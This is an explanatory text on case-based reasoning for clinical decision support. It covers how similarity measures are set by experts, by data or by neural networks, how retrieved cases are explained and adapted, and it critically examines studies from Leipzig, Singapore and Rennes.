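| Query | 90 kg | 1.90 m | 24.9 |
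| F | 90 kg | 1.60 m | 35.2 |
| G | 65 kg | 1.62 m | 24.8 |

If similarity falls linearly to 0 at a difference of 50 kg or 50 cm, and weight and height count equally, F scores 0.70 and G scores 0.47. The system picks F, who is obese, as the better match for a patient of normal build. If it compares BMI instead, with similarity reaching 0 at a difference of 20, F scores 0.49 and G scores 0.99. The doctor has added only the knowledge of how to combine two existing measurements.

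The manual requires a completion rule to be true in every situation, and users can't change its result. A rule that calculates BMI from weight and height qualifies because it follows the definition of BMI. "Patients over 80 are frail" doesn't qualify because some aren't, and users couldn't correct the false value the rule would give those patients. A derived attribute also repeats information from the fields it comes from. If the hospital compared patients on weight and height as well as BMI, body size would count more than the doctor may have intended.

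### A case base of 102 throat cancer patients

In *Decision Support for Oropharyngeal Cancer Patients Based on Data-Driven Similarity Metrics*, Buyer, Oeser and colleagues (2022) used both experts and data to choose the attributes. They studied the records of 102 patients at the University Hospital of Leipzig with cancer of the oropharynx, the middle part of the throat. A tumour board at the hospital, a meeting of specialists from several disciplines, had discussed each patient. The researchers wanted to find earlier patients similar enough to inform the choice of first treatment and of any further (adjuvant) treatment after surgery.

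The team came from a centre for computer-assisted surgery and the hospital's head and neck surgery department. It took its initial attributes, 19 for the first decision and 14 for the second, from the hospital's clinical information system. These attributes described the patient (such as age and other serious illnesses), the tumour (such as its size and spread) and, for the second decision, the laboratory findings after surgery. They also included the ECOG score, a rating of general fitness in which 0 means normal activity and higher numbers mean greater limitations.

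The team then shortened the lists using the records of 81 patients. It measured how strongly each attribute correlated with the recorded treatment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept those that scored above 0.3 and passed a significance test. For the first treatment, the team reports that six attributes remained but names eight: the stage of the main tumour, spread to the lymph nodes, distant metastases, the ECOG score, and invasion of four nearby structures. Distant metastases had the highest correlation, at 0.89. Seven attributes remained for the second decision, and the strongest, at 0.92, was whether the cancer had broken through the wall of a lymph node. The team considered both lists consistent with what tumour boards look at.

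It used the same method to compare the values of an attribute. Patients with an ECOG score of 1 received much the same treatment as those with a score of 0, but patients with a score of 2 received very different treatment from those with a score of 0. The team had expected this, since clinicians usually make no relevant distinction between scores of 0 and 1.

To judge the result, the team searched the 81 patients for matches to the other 21 and checked whether the matched patients had received the same treatment. It repeated this with ten random splits of the data. For the first treatment, the treatments agreed in every match, a score of 1.0. For adjuvant treatment, Buyer and colleagues report a mean of 0.957, with a minimum of 0.71 and a maximum of 0.96. These three figures can't all be right, because if one of the ten runs scored 0.71 and none exceeded 0.96, the mean could be at most about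 0.94.

The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks. In a typical run, only eight of the 21 patients had any match, and the score excludes the rest. Two thirds of all the patients had surgery first, so if surgery counts as one treatment, about half of all possible pairs would agree by chance. The matching rule also did not count any difference with a weight of 0.5 or less. The four kinds of invasion had weights of 0.32 to 0.46, so if the team applied the rule as stated, these four of the eight attributes it had kept could never have prevented a match.

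The test measured agreement with the hospital's past decisions, not whether patients survived longer or had fewer complications. A match therefore shows a doctor what Leipzig did for a similar patient, but not whether it was the best choice. Buyer and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that it covers a single hospital and that a patient's wishes may have led to a different treatment from the one the board advised.

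### Missing attributes, proxies and misleading outcomes

The same study shows why the right attributes depend on the question. Infection with human papillomavirus (HPV) is an important factor in how patients with this cancer fare, but doctors didn't use it to choose treatment, and the team didn't keep it as an attribute. That is reasonable for a system that predicts treatment, but anyone who reused the case descriptions to predict survival would be missing an important factor.

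An attribute that the designers leave out can't affect any comparison, whatever the weights. Suppose two 78-year-olds with medium frailty have the same planned operation. One goes home to a spouse after six days, while the other lives alone and waits until day 13 for a place in a care home. If the hospital doesn't record who is at home, the two cases look identical. A doctor might notice the conflicting outcomes if shown both cases, but has no warning if shown only the first. A developer can find such gaps by searching for nearly identical cases with very different outcomes and asking an expert what might explain the difference. Sometimes the answer will be chance or a typing error. The search fails if the stored cases don't differ on the missing attribute, for instance because they all come from one hospital with an unusual discharge policy. The fault may appear only when another hospital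 uses the system.

Proxies, attributes that stand in for something the case doesn't record directly, are harder for a user to notice. A hospital might use the number of clinic visits in the past year as a sign of how ill a patient is. But equally ill patients may go less often if they live far from the clinic. The system would then match them with healthier patients and predict stays that are too short. Removing their address from the record wouldn't help, because the number of visits would still understate how ill they are.

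Developers can look for this by comparing the system's errors for different groups, such as rural and urban patients. They need to know each patient's group to do so, so it can be useful to record it even if the similarity measure ignores it. The doctor can't make the same check from the screen. Some people understand fairness as a comparison between how people or groups are treated (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Algorithmic Fairness*), and the few cases retrieved for one patient don't allow that comparison. Mitra, Mathew and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness in case-based reasoning*, developed three ways to make outcomes more equal between two groups when the system makes a yes-or-no decision. Equal outcomes are not always the right goal, though. If the rural patients really are older and frailer, a fair system should predict longer stays for them.

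The outcome field can mislead too, as it would in Leipzig if the board's usual choice were wrong for some patients. Testing the system on held-out cases won't reveal this, because their outcomes come from the same decisions. The hospital would need to follow up what happened to the patients, compare its results with those of hospitals that treat similar patients differently, or ask outside specialists to judge a sample of cases without seeing the original decision. Recording the date of each decision helps when guidelines have changed, since a doctor can then see that a treatment predates the change. If no one checks and the hospital has overtreated one kind of patient for years, the retrieved cases will all show the same treatment, and a doctor could easily take their agreement as evidence that the treatment is right.

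## How experts and data set the similarity measure

In the hospital example, two invented sets of weights gave predictions three days apart. Designers of a real system can ask experts for the weights and for the curves and tables that score each attribute, or calculate them from past outcomes. They can also train a neural network to do the whole comparison.

| Source of the measure | What goes in | What comes out | What a reader can inspect |
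|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | Judgements about which differences matter | Weights, curves and tables of scores | Every number, though often not the reason for it |
| Several experts | Ratings the group agrees on | One list of weights | Every number, but not who disagreed |
| Clinical decision tree | Guidelines and the order in which clinicians ask questions | A choice of attributes, their weights and an order of elimination | The tree and each step of the search |
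| Fitting to outcomes | Past cases with known outcomes | Weights, sometimes also local similarities | The numbers and the data behind them |
| Neural network | Pairs of past cases marked as same or different | A score for any two cases | The score and the retrieved case |

### Numbers stated by an expert

An expert can easily state some knowledge as a table. Feuillâtre, Auffret and colleagues give an example from cardiology in *Similarity measures and attribute selection for case-based reasoning* (2020). Doctors grade the calcium deposits in an artery as none, mild, moderate, heavy or massive. A clinician set a distance for each of the ten pairs of grades, from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different). None and mild are 0.15 apart because they lead to similar decisions, while none and heavy are 0.9 apart. Numbering the grades from 1 to 5 would have made every step count equally.

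A reader can question each number separately. For example, none and mild are 0.15 apart, and mild and heavy are 0.5 apart, so going from none to heavy through mild adds up to 0.65, less than the direct distance of 0.9. The clinician may well have intended this, but it prevents the designer from using a ball tree to speed up the search.

Weights are harder to state, since few doctors think of frailty as having a weight of 0.5. According to Grewenig and colleagues, experts usually have an intuitive sense of which attributes matter more, but expressing it in formulas and numbers takes a different skill.

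### Three clinicians agree on weights

A group of experts is less likely than one expert to build a personal habit into the measure. In *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2021), a group of three clinicians set the weights for a system at a public clinic in Singapore. The patients had one or more of type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats. The system predicts whether a patient will, within five years, develop a complication affecting the eyes, feet, kidneys, heart or large blood vessels.

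The researchers began with 16,144 patients and removed 6,085 who already had a complication. They used 7,041 of the remaining 10,059 as the case base and 3,018 for testing. About a quarter of the 10,059 later developed a complication.

Each case has 69 numerical attributes, most of them about medication. The clinicians agreed on ratings from 1 (least important) to 10 (most important). They rated related attributes together, so they only had to settle nine ratings:

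| Attributes | Rating |
|---|---|
| Years with each of the three conditions | 10 |
| Age | 5 |
| HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) | 5 |
| Number of drugs for each condition | 5 |
| Blood pressure | 2.5 |
| Body mass index | 2 |
| Number of drugs in each class | 2 |
| Cholesterol and other blood fats | 1.5 |
| Daily dose of each drug | 1 |

The system rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1 and finds the ten nearest patients. The predicted risk is the share of them who had a complication, so four out of ten gives 40%.

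This list is short enough for any doctor to read, but its effect also depends on the distance formula. If d₁ to d₆₉ are the differences between two patients on each attribute, and w₁ to w₆₉ are the ratings, then

distance = √((w₁d₁)² + (w₂d₂)² + … + (w₆₉d₆₉)²)

The formula also squares the ratings, so a 10 counts four times as much as a 5 under the root, and a hundred times as much as a 1. A clinician who gave one attribute a 10 and another a 5 may have meant that the first was twice as important. If two patients differed equally on all 69 attributes, the three durations would make up about 55% of the total under the root, although they have only 22% of the rating points. Some attributes also overlap. A patient who takes the diabetes drug metformin differs from one who takes no diabetes drugs on three attributes: the dose, the number of drugs in that class and the number of diabetes drugs.

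Fang and colleagues compared the system with three other kinds of model trained on the same patients. They scored each by its AUROC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who had a complication than for a random patient who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.766 | 0.746 to 0.785 |
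| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.764 | 0.744 to 0.784 |
| Similar patients, with the clinicians' ratings | 0.718 | 0.697 to 0.739 |
| Logistic regression | 0.695 | 0.672 to 0.718 |
| Similar patients, all attributes equal | 0.688 | 0.667 to 0.709 |

The clinicians' ratings appear to have raised the score by 0.03. But the paper gives the same score and interval, 0.688 (0.667 to 0.709), for an earlier version of the system that used five neighbours instead of ten. This could be a coincidence or a copying mistake, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

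The researchers also compared the clinicians' ratings with the importance of each attribute in logistic regression and the random forest. Individual drugs mattered little in both the ratings and the models, but the rankings otherwise differed. The study doesn't show which ranking is better for finding similar patients, because the researchers never used the models' numbers in the similarity measure. They set the weights by hand to show how expert knowledge could be used and to keep the numbers simple.

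The three sets of numbers also measure different things. A regression coefficient estimates how risk changes with one attribute when the others stay the same. The random forest's importance score reflects how much an attribute helped separate patients with complications from those without. The clinicians rated how important each attribute was, and the system used their ratings to weight the differences between two patients.

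A doctor can at least trace a surprising match back to the ratings. In a mock consultation, the ten patients nearest to a 40-year-old man included a 59-year-old. Both had lived with the three conditions for about five years and had almost identical HbA1c levels. A doctor who thinks the 19-year age gap should have ruled out the match can dispute the rating of 5 for age.

### A measure built on a clinical decision tree

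A weighted sum lets a good match on one attribute make up for a poor match on another, but clinicians often rule options out one at a time. Feuillâtre and colleagues studied a procedure in which doctors replace a narrowed heart valve without open surgery, usually by passing the new valve through an artery. The doctors have to choose a route to the heart and the type and size of valve. They prefer the femoral artery in the upper thigh, so they first check whether the arteries on that route are wide enough and, if so, how twisted and calcified they are. An earlier patient of the same age and weight is little help in choosing the route if that patient's arteries were wide and the new patient's are narrow.

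The researchers drew up one decision tree for the route and another for the valve, using guidelines, medical papers and the clinicians' own experience. Each tree determines which attributes the system compares, and how much they count. If a tree has L levels, an attribute on level l gets the weight

weight = (L − l + 1) / L

With four levels, the weights from the top down are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

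The tree also sets the order of the search. The system first compares cases only on the top-level attributes and discards the less similar half. It then adds the second-level attributes, compares the remaining cases, discards half again, and continues down the tree. It stops discarding cases when another cut would leave 20 or fewer. With 138 cases, it can cut the case base to 69 and then to about 34. A discarded case can't come back, even if it matches well on every other attribute. A doctor can follow each of these steps, and a hospital with different rules can change the tree.

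The test used 138 cases from the University Hospital of Rennes, but these seem to represent only about 69 real patients, because the researchers doubled the case base by adding an altered copy of each real case, with the same treatment. For instance, they changed age, weight and height by up to 10%, and moved some graded attributes up or down one grade.

They compared their measure with two others. One was the heterogeneous Euclidean-overlap metric (HEOM), a standard measure which here weighted all attributes equally and treated any two different categories as completely different. The other took its weights from a *genetic algorithm*, a program that tries many sets of weights, keeps the most successful, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. The algorithm ran for 300 generations and used no clinical knowledge.

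In the first test, the system took each of the 138 cases in turn as the query and retrieved the most similar case from the rest. The tree-based measure had a sensitivity (roughly, the share of cases for which it found the right answer) of 0.88 for the route and 0.94 for the valve, compared with 0.53 and 0.79 for a standard measure. The tree-based measure often confused the left and right femoral arteries, and when the researchers counted these as one route, its sensitivity rose to 0.98. For the three rarer routes, both other measures scored below 0.5.

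In the second test, the real patients formed the case base and the altered copies were the queries. When the four most similar cases voted on the valve, the tree-based measure was right for 90% of the queries, compared with 63% for the genetic algorithm's weights. With only the nearest case, the figures were 98% and 65%.

The altered copies make these results look better than they should. In the second test, every query is a modified version of a patient in the case base. In the first test, the case base still holds the query's copy or original, which had the same treatment. Feuillâtre and colleagues also kept measurements in the copies consistent with the treatment. For example, they set the valve area within the range the manufacturer recommends for the valve the patient received. Valve area is at the top of the tree for choosing a valve, so the copies follow a rule that the measure already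 contains. They also ran the first test on the real patients alone, and their measure again came first. This is better evidence, though the sample is small.

Whatever the doctors had done counted as the right answer, as in the Leipzig study of throat cancer, so a measure built from the rules doctors follow ought to do well. It is also unclear which part of the method helped most, because the tree-based measure differed from the others in attributes, weights and search order all at once.

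### Weights calculated from outcomes

The genetic algorithm in Rennes is one way to fit weights to past cases. Stahl developed others, including one that learns weights from users' feedback on the order of the retrieved cases. He and Gabel also used an evolutionary algorithm (the class of methods that includes genetic algorithms) to learn the curves and tables for individual attributes.

Karmen, Gietzelt and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for a similarity measure for clinical attributes*, calculate both the weights and the local similarities from how long patients lived. They point out that in complicated areas of medicine, even specialists in the same field may disagree about how much an attribute matters. Their method draws a survival curve for each value of an attribute, which shows the share of patients still alive as time passes. If the curves for men and women almost coincide, then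 sex makes little difference and the system treats men and women as similar. If patients without metastases live much longer than those with advanced ones, there is a large area between the two curves. The local similarity is

local similarity = e^(−area between the two curves)

so it is 1 when the area is zero and approaches 0 as the area grows. To get an attribute's weight, the method takes the largest area between any two of its curves. It divides this by the area between the curves for patients who survived and patients who died, which is the largest area possible.

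A doctor may find two survival curves easier to discuss than a weight of 0.3. But the similarity calculated from them depends on the unit of time. The area between two curves equals the difference in average survival over the period, so a difference of half a year gives a similarity of e^(−0.5), or 0.61, if the designer measures time in years, and e^(−6), or 0.002, if the designer uses months.

Karmen and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated case bases, each with 1,000 patients and 28 attributes. They designed four of the attributes to affect survival and filled the other 24 at random. On average, the four important attributes got weights almost seven times as high as the random ones. The ten most similar patients shared the query's value on these four attributes 91% to 99.8% of the time, compared with 66% to 83% for HEOM. So the method can find a pattern the researchers built into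 the data, but they hadn't yet tried it on real patients. It also considers each attribute separately, so it would miss a type of cancer that only shows up in a combination of attributes.

### When experts and data disagree

When experts and data disagree, either could be wrong. Suppose a clinic follows up patients with very high blood sugar more closely than others. Those patients may then have fewer complications than they otherwise would, and a program that fits weights to outcomes would give blood sugar too little weight. Experts could also be mistaken. For example, doctors may consider an attribute important because they learned to ask about it, even though it makes no difference to the outcome.

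Experts' weights may be most valuable when cases are scarce. The genetic algorithm in Rennes had few patients to learn from, especially for the rarer routes, whereas the clinicians had rules even for routes they seldom used. In Singapore, where there were over 7,000 patients to learn from, two models without expert weights predicted better than the system that used them. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that the number of cases made the difference.

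If the clinicians rank an attribute high but it ranks low in the data, a developer could find the patients whose nearest neighbours change when the attribute's weight changes, and show the clinicians both sets of neighbours. Judging whether two patients are comparable is closer to clinicians' everyday work than choosing a number from 1 to 10. The developer could then test both sets of weights on cases not used to set them. Neither study reports doing this.

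### A measure learned by a neural network

A neural network can learn the whole comparison instead of a weight for each attribute. Mathisen, Aamodt and colleagues (2019), in *Learning similarity measures from data*, describe any similarity measure as two steps. The first, G, turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers. The second, C, compares the two lists:

similarity(x, y) = C(G(x), G(y))

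Experts can design both steps, for example by deciding that mileage matters more than colour when comparing used cars. A method that only learns weights leaves the cases as they are and learns part of C. A *siamese network* learns G. It passes the two cases through identical copies of one network and applies a fixed distance formula to the resulting embeddings. Mathisen and colleagues' network, eSNN, learns both steps. It subtracts one embedding from the other, ignores the signs so that the order of the cases doesn't matter, and passes the differences through further layers to get a score.

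The training data are pairs of past cases, marked 1 if they belong to the same class and 0 if they don't, so no expert has to say what makes two cases alike. But these marks are the same as the scores in Richter's extreme measure, which explains nothing. A network trained on them only approximates that measure, but the closer it gets, the more it resembles a classifier that also displays a case. One design that Mathisen and colleagues tested was an ordinary classifier, and it treated two cases as similar if it gave them similar class probabilities.

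They tested six measures on 14 public datasets. For each held-out case, they found the most similar stored case and counted an error if the two belonged to different classes. These are the average error rates after the longer of two training runs:

| Measure | Average error |
|---|---|
| eSNN, which learns both steps | 18% |
| Distance between a classifier's outputs | 19% |
| Two earlier neural network designs | 20% each |
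| Equal weights | 28% |
| Equal weights, with local similarities fitted to the data | 30% |

Most of the improvement over equal weights came from a few datasets. The error fell from 43% to 2% on a balance scale dataset and from 32% to 3% on a noughts and crosses dataset. In both, the answer depends on how the attributes combine. For example, which way the scale tips depends on weight multiplied by distance on each side, and a weighted sum of local similarities can't represent that. On a dataset about types of glass, equal weights did slightly better than eSNN, with an error of 5% compared with 6%.

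None of the six measures used weights from an expert, so although learning beat equal weights on most of these datasets, the study doesn't show that it beats a measure a specialist has carefully tuned. Mathisen and colleagues say that in practice designers should weight attributes by importance.

A user can see which case the network retrieved and its similarity score, but has no list of weights to read. Mathisen and colleagues suggest changing a query's attributes until the nearest case belongs to a different class, and mapping where the class changes. This would show some of what the network had learned, but they left it for future work.

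### Displays that show where a score comes from

A measure with readable weights can still be hard to check from its final scores. Bach and Mork (2020), in *On the Explanation of Similarity for Developing and Deploying CBR Systems*, found this when they worked on health applications with experts from another field. For each retrieved case, they use three bar charts to show each attribute's local similarity, its weight, and the product of the two. Their example uses public data on 768 women, some of whom have diabetes. Two retrieved cases have almost the same score, 0.62 and 0.60, but the charts show that the first matches the query mainly on glucose level, while the second matches less well on glucose and better on body mass index.

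In the hospital example, with the weights that favour frailty, patient C's similarity of 0.825 consists of 0.285 from age, 0.5 from frailty and only 0.04 from surgery. If a surgeon objects that an emergency patient shouldn't rank so high, the designer can see that the local similarity for surgery is already low, at 0.2, and that the problem is surgery's small weight.

Some faults only show up across the whole case base. Grewenig and colleagues describe SimViz, a tool that helps designers find modelling errors and bad data by showing how similarities are distributed as well as how individual cases compare. Suppose a system rescales ages using the lowest and highest values on record, and someone has typed 780 instead of 78. All the other patients would then look almost the same age. A designer would probably miss this when looking at one pair of patients, but would easily see it in a chart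 where nearly every pair scored close to 1 for age.

Time series need a different display, because the system has to select which moments to compare. For example, one patient's fever may rise over 12 hours and another's over 24. Dynamic time warping can stretch one curve to fit the other, matching peak with peak. Schander, Schultheis and Bergmann (2026), in *Explanation of Similarities in Temporal Case-Based Reasoning by Visualization*, draw both series and connect the points the measure has matched. An expert can then see whether the measure has paired the start of one fever with the end of another. Participants in a small, exploratory study found the connected curves understandable and useful. The paper also considers turning each series into a coloured grid, which makes a large collection quicker to browse but makes it harder to tell which part of the original series a colour represents.

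### Changing the measure during use

The displays are more useful if viewers can also change the similarity measure. Stahl and Roth-Berghofer designed the free tool myCBR so that even beginners could build a first case-based application. Its users can edit a similarity measure on screen and test it immediately. SimViz can now work with the programming library CBRkit, so a designer can change parts of a measure and see the new results. Schander and colleagues' requirements for their display include letting users change both local and global similarity and run a new search on a selected part of a series.

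All three are mainly for people who build or maintain systems. The system in Rennes lets the doctor choose, before each search, how many similar cases to retrieve. A system could go further and give the doctor a slider for each weight. This would make sense if the doctor's question changes, for example from length of stay to the risk of infection.

It would also let users adjust the weights until they got the answer they wanted. In the hospital example, a tiny change in the weight for age added three days to the predicted stay, and a manager who needed the bed could move the slider back to remove them. To guard against this, the system could keep the original prediction on the screen next to the new one and record who changed what. Seeing the prediction jump after such a small change would also warn an honest user not to rely on it.

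### Language models as knowledge engineers

A knowledge engineer interviews experts and turns what they know into a form a computer can use. Lenz and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this for similarity measures. Their system, LLsiM, uses the model to score similarity directly, pick the better match of two cases, or choose the settings of a similarity measure. They compared the resulting rankings with those from hand-built measures in three domains. The direct scores matched the experts' rankings poorly, but the measures the model configured came close.

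Language models have improved a lot since this 2025 study, so the result for direct scores may be out of date. Configuring a measure has another advantage however good the model is, because an expert can read and correct the measure's weights and tables before anyone uses it, whereas the reasons for direct scores stay inside the model. After the expert has checked the measure, the system can calculate every similarity without the language model.

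The comparison treats the hand-built measures as the standard, so a model that corrected an expert's mistakes would score worse than one that reproduced them. The researchers would need to test the measures on real outcomes to find out which was better.

Brand and colleagues used language models to draft the vocabulary and cases for a model factory. They expect language models to help with all four knowledge containers, though they didn't test similarity measures. They argue that a prompt should include at least one example of existing knowledge and the output wanted from it, because the language model otherwise has no information about the format the system needs. An expert can write the example by hand, or the designer can borrow one already made by hand for a case-based system in a similar field.

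### How much work this asks of experts

Some methods require much more work from experts than others. The three clinicians in Singapore only had to agree on nine ratings. The experts in Rennes helped draw up two decision trees and set the distances for each graded attribute, with ten numbers for calcification alone. Training a network like eSNN requires no work from experts at this stage, but it does require many past cases with known outcomes.

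In early 2026, Grewenig and colleagues asked the case-based reasoning research community which parts of building a system are hardest for experts with no knowledge engineering experience. They invited everyone on the mailing list of the field's main conference, and 22 people replied. On a scale from 1 (not difficult) to 5 (extremely difficult), 77% gave a 4 or 5 to capturing adaptation knowledge and 68% to designing similarity measures. Only 32% rated defining what a case records that high.

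Sixteen of the 22 respondents were academics, and they were rating how hard the work is for other people. Fifteen had built a system with domain experts, so they had at least seen the difficulties. Three of them said that explaining case-based reasoning and similarity was among the hardest parts of working with experts. But someone who has studied similarity measures for years may misjudge what a surgeon would find difficult, and Grewenig and colleagues say that future surveys need more responses from the experts themselves.

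The respondents also rated eight kinds of support. The most popular, which 15 of the 22 considered useful, was a tool that lets experts adjust weights and immediately see which cases the system would retrieve. Only 10 found it useful to have AI suggest weights based on past outcomes. When asked what experts had done in their projects, respondents mentioned supplying data and knowledge 11 times, testing 5 times and modelling the knowledge only 3 times. So in most of these projects, a developer probably turned the experts' knowledge into numbers.

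## How old solutions are adapted, checked and stored

The forecast of 6.9 days for the 78-year-old averaged the recorded stays of B and C without adjusting them. But B was 16 years younger than the new patient, and C came in as an emergency. A doctor would probably add to B's 5 days and subtract from C's 9. A system makes such corrections in the adaptation step, which respondents to the survey by Grewenig and colleagues rated as the hardest part for experts.

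### Copying, substitution and replay

The simplest way to reuse an old solution is to copy it, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does with a label. *Substitution* keeps the structure of the old solution and replaces some of its parts, while *transformation* also changes the structure. CHEF, a meal-planning program from the 1980s, did both. In an example from Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues, CHEF has to plan a dish with chicken and snow peas. It retrieves a recipe for beef and broccoli, swaps the ingredients, and adds a step for skinning the chicken.

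*Replay* reuses the steps that led to the old solution instead of the solution itself. Prodigy/Analogy, a general planning program, stored the goals, choices and dead ends from working out each plan. According to Aamodt and Plaza, it tried the choices that had worked before, avoided the ones that had failed, and went back to ordinary planning if the old plan stopped working.

Suppose a doctor once calculated a patient's drug dose from weight and kidney function. Copying would give a new patient the same dose. Substitution might replace the drug with one the new patient tolerates better. Replay would repeat the calculation with the new patient's weight and kidney function. Replay gives a reader the most to check, but it only works if someone recorded the calculation as well as the dose.

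### Why adaptation rules are hard to write

Developers usually write adaptation rules by hand. Leake, Kinley and Wilson point out in *Learning to Improve Case Adaptation by Introspective Reasoning and CBR* that this takes domain knowledge that may not be available in advance. People often choose case-based reasoning for fields with plenty of examples and little theory, such as hearing disorders, which PROTOS diagnosed. Writing an adaptation rule takes some theory, so experts have to supply the kind of knowledge that the cases were meant to replace.

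A surgeon may be able to say whether one patient will stay longer than C did, but a rule also has to work for patients the surgeon has never met. It has to give a number of days, which may depend on the patient's age and frailty, so "Emergency patients stay longer" isn't enough. With two kinds of surgery, three levels of frailty and four age bands, there are 24 kinds of patient and 552 possible changes from one kind to another. Writing a rule for each change is impractical, so designers usually assume that the effects of the separate differences add up, which may be wrong.

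It is easier for experts if the system learns from corrections they would make anyway. DIAL, a program that planned responses to disasters, first searched for a stored adaptation that suited the current plan. If it found none, it tried a general rule, and if that failed, a person changed the plan by hand. DIAL then stored successful manual changes for reuse. Grewenig and colleagues similarly suggest that systems record how experts edit proposed solutions and turn recurring edits into candidate rules.

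### Adjustments learned from pairs of cases

Stored cases can also supply the adjustments. The *case-difference heuristic*, which Hanney and Keane introduced in 1996, compares two stored cases and attributes the difference in their outcomes to the difference in their descriptions. In *Learning Adaptations for Case-Based Classification*, Ye, Leake and colleagues give the example of two very similar apartments, one with carpet and one with a wooden floor. If the apartment with the wooden floor costs $200 more to rent, the system learns that changing from carpet to wood adds $200 to the rent.

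In the hospital's case base, A and E differ only in the type of surgery. A had planned surgery and stayed 11 days, while E was an emergency and stayed 16, so changing from emergency to planned surgery subtracts 5 days. D and E differ only in age. E was 16 years older and stayed 2 days longer, so 16 more years add 2 days. The system can now adjust both of the cases it retrieved:

| Retrieved case | How it differs from the new patient | Source of the adjustment | Recorded stay | Adjusted stay |
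|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 16 years younger | D and E | 5 days | 5 + 2 = 7 days |
| C | Emergency surgery | A and E | 9 days | 9 − 5 = 4 days |

This ignores the two-year age gap between C and the new patient. With the same similarities as before, the weighted average falls from 6.9 days to 5.5.

Both adjustments come from very frail patients, whereas B, C and the new patient have medium frailty. If emergency surgery sets frail patients back more than others, taking 5 days off C's stay is too much. Each adjustment also depends on a single pair of patients, and E is in both. If E stayed longer because of an infection, both adjustments are wrong.

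The designer also has to choose whether the system learns changes in days or in percentages. A's stay was 31% shorter than E's, and E's was 14% longer than D's. If the system applies these percentages, B becomes 5.7 days, C becomes 6.2, and the forecast is 5.9. The five records don't show which version is right.

Pairs that differ in only one attribute are rare. Among the five patients, only two of the ten possible pairs do. A system can instead look for the pair whose difference is most similar to the one it needs. Other systems use the pairs to learn general rules, an approach that *Case Base Mining for Adaptation Knowledge Acquisition* traces back to Hanney and Keane. *Adaptation Knowledge Discovery from a Case Base* describes CABAMAKA, which searched for adaptation knowledge in the differences between cases and was tested successfully in a decision-support system for breast cancer treatment.

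Some cases need several adjustments. To use patient D, for example, the hospital would have to adjust for age, frailty and surgery, and an error in any of the three would affect the answer. *Robust Adaptation, Machine Learning Driven Adaptation, and Their Implications in Case-Based Reasoning* (Ye, 2022) describes a method called ROAD that applies rules in sequence but can return to a real stored case on the way. This limits how far the answer drifts from real cases.

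### Neural networks that learn the adjustment

A neural network can learn from many pairs of cases at once, and nobody has to decide whether the adjustment should be a fixed amount or a percentage. *Applying the Case Difference Heuristic to Learn Adaptations from Deep Network Features* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to estimate people's ages from 22,578 photographs. For each new photograph, the system retrieved a similar face with a known age. A network trained on random pairs of faces then estimated the age difference between the two, and the system added this to the known age. For comparison, the researchers trained a network with the same inner design to estimate age directly from one photograph.

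The table gives the average errors in years when another network, trained to find faces of similar age, did the retrieval:

| Ages in training | Ages in test | Direct estimate | Retrieved age, unchanged | Retrieved age, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 20 to 50 | Under 20 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| 20 to 50 | 50 to 70 | 15.5 | 14.8 | 12.0 |
| 20 to 50 | Over 70 | 32.8 | 33.0 | 28.8 |

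Adaptation made the estimates slightly worse when the training photographs covered all ages. The researchers attribute this to training on random pairs, which taught the network about large age gaps, while the retrieved faces were already close in age. With a simpler retrieval method that left larger gaps, adaptation reduced the error from 9.6 years to 8.1. Adapted estimates also beat direct ones for ages missing from the training data, but an error of 29 years, compared with 33 for the direct estimate, is still too large to be of much use.

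In later tests on ten other datasets, Ye found the same mismatch between retrieval and adaptation. On an energy-efficiency dataset, adaptation reduced the error of simple retrieval from 14.6% to 13.0% but raised the error of learned retrieval from 2.2% to 4.9%. To fix this, Ye trains the two steps in turns, so that retrieval learns to find cases the system can adapt and adaptation learns to handle the cases it will receive. Results on unfamiliar queries varied too much to show that adaptation has an advantage there.

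### What a learned adjustment can hide

A doctor who doubts the hospital's adjustment for surgery can look up cases A and E. If a neural network makes the adjustment, the screen still shows a real earlier patient, but the doctor sees only the size of the adjustment.

The retrieved case's outcome may not affect the new prediction. In one classification design that Ye and colleagues tested, the network predicts a class from the descriptions of the retrieved case and the query, without receiving the retrieved case's class. A medical system built this way could show an earlier patient's diagnosis next to the new prediction, but changing that diagnosis in the record wouldn't change the prediction unless someone retrained the network. Ye and colleagues also tried giving the network the retrieved case's class, and accuracy was almost identical.

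A network like this could learn to ignore the old case and solve the new problem directly. Ye and colleagues argue that theirs did not, because it gave some weight to the old case's description and its accuracy differed significantly from an ordinary classifier's on several datasets. This evidence is weak, because a weight above zero can have almost no effect, and two networks trained on different inputs may well differ in accuracy anyway.

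Ye's thesis offers a stricter design, in which the network predicts only the difference between the two outcomes and the system applies it to the old one. According to Ye, this guarantees that the network learns adaptation. The old outcome now always counts, but the network also receives enough information to work out the full description of the query. It could therefore learn a forecast *f* for any case and subtract one forecast from the other. If *y* is the old outcome, then

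prediction = y + f(query) − f(old case) = f(query) + (y − f(old case))

The network could make its own forecast for the new patient and correct it by the error it would have made on the old one. The old case would then supply only the correction, while most of the reasoning would be inside *f*, where nobody could follow it. The reasoning can be similarly hidden when a language model rewrites an old solution.

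A developer can test for the more extreme problem by changing the outcome of a retrieved case and checking whether the prediction changes. If B had stayed 8 days instead of 5, the hospital's forecast would rise by about 1.5 days. Ye's stricter design would also pass this test, so users need to see the adjustment too. Grewenig and colleagues suggest showing the query, the retrieved case and the adapted solution side by side, with a trace of the changes. For C, the trace could read "9 days, minus 5 for planned surgery, based on A and E".

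### Retrieving cases that are easy to adapt

Smyth and Keane warn that the most similar case may be impossible to adapt, and this applies in the hospital too. With the weights that favour age, the most similar patient is A, who was frailer than the new patient. No two of the five patients differ only in frailty, so the system has no simple adjustment for it. B and C differ from the new patient only in ways the system can adjust for.

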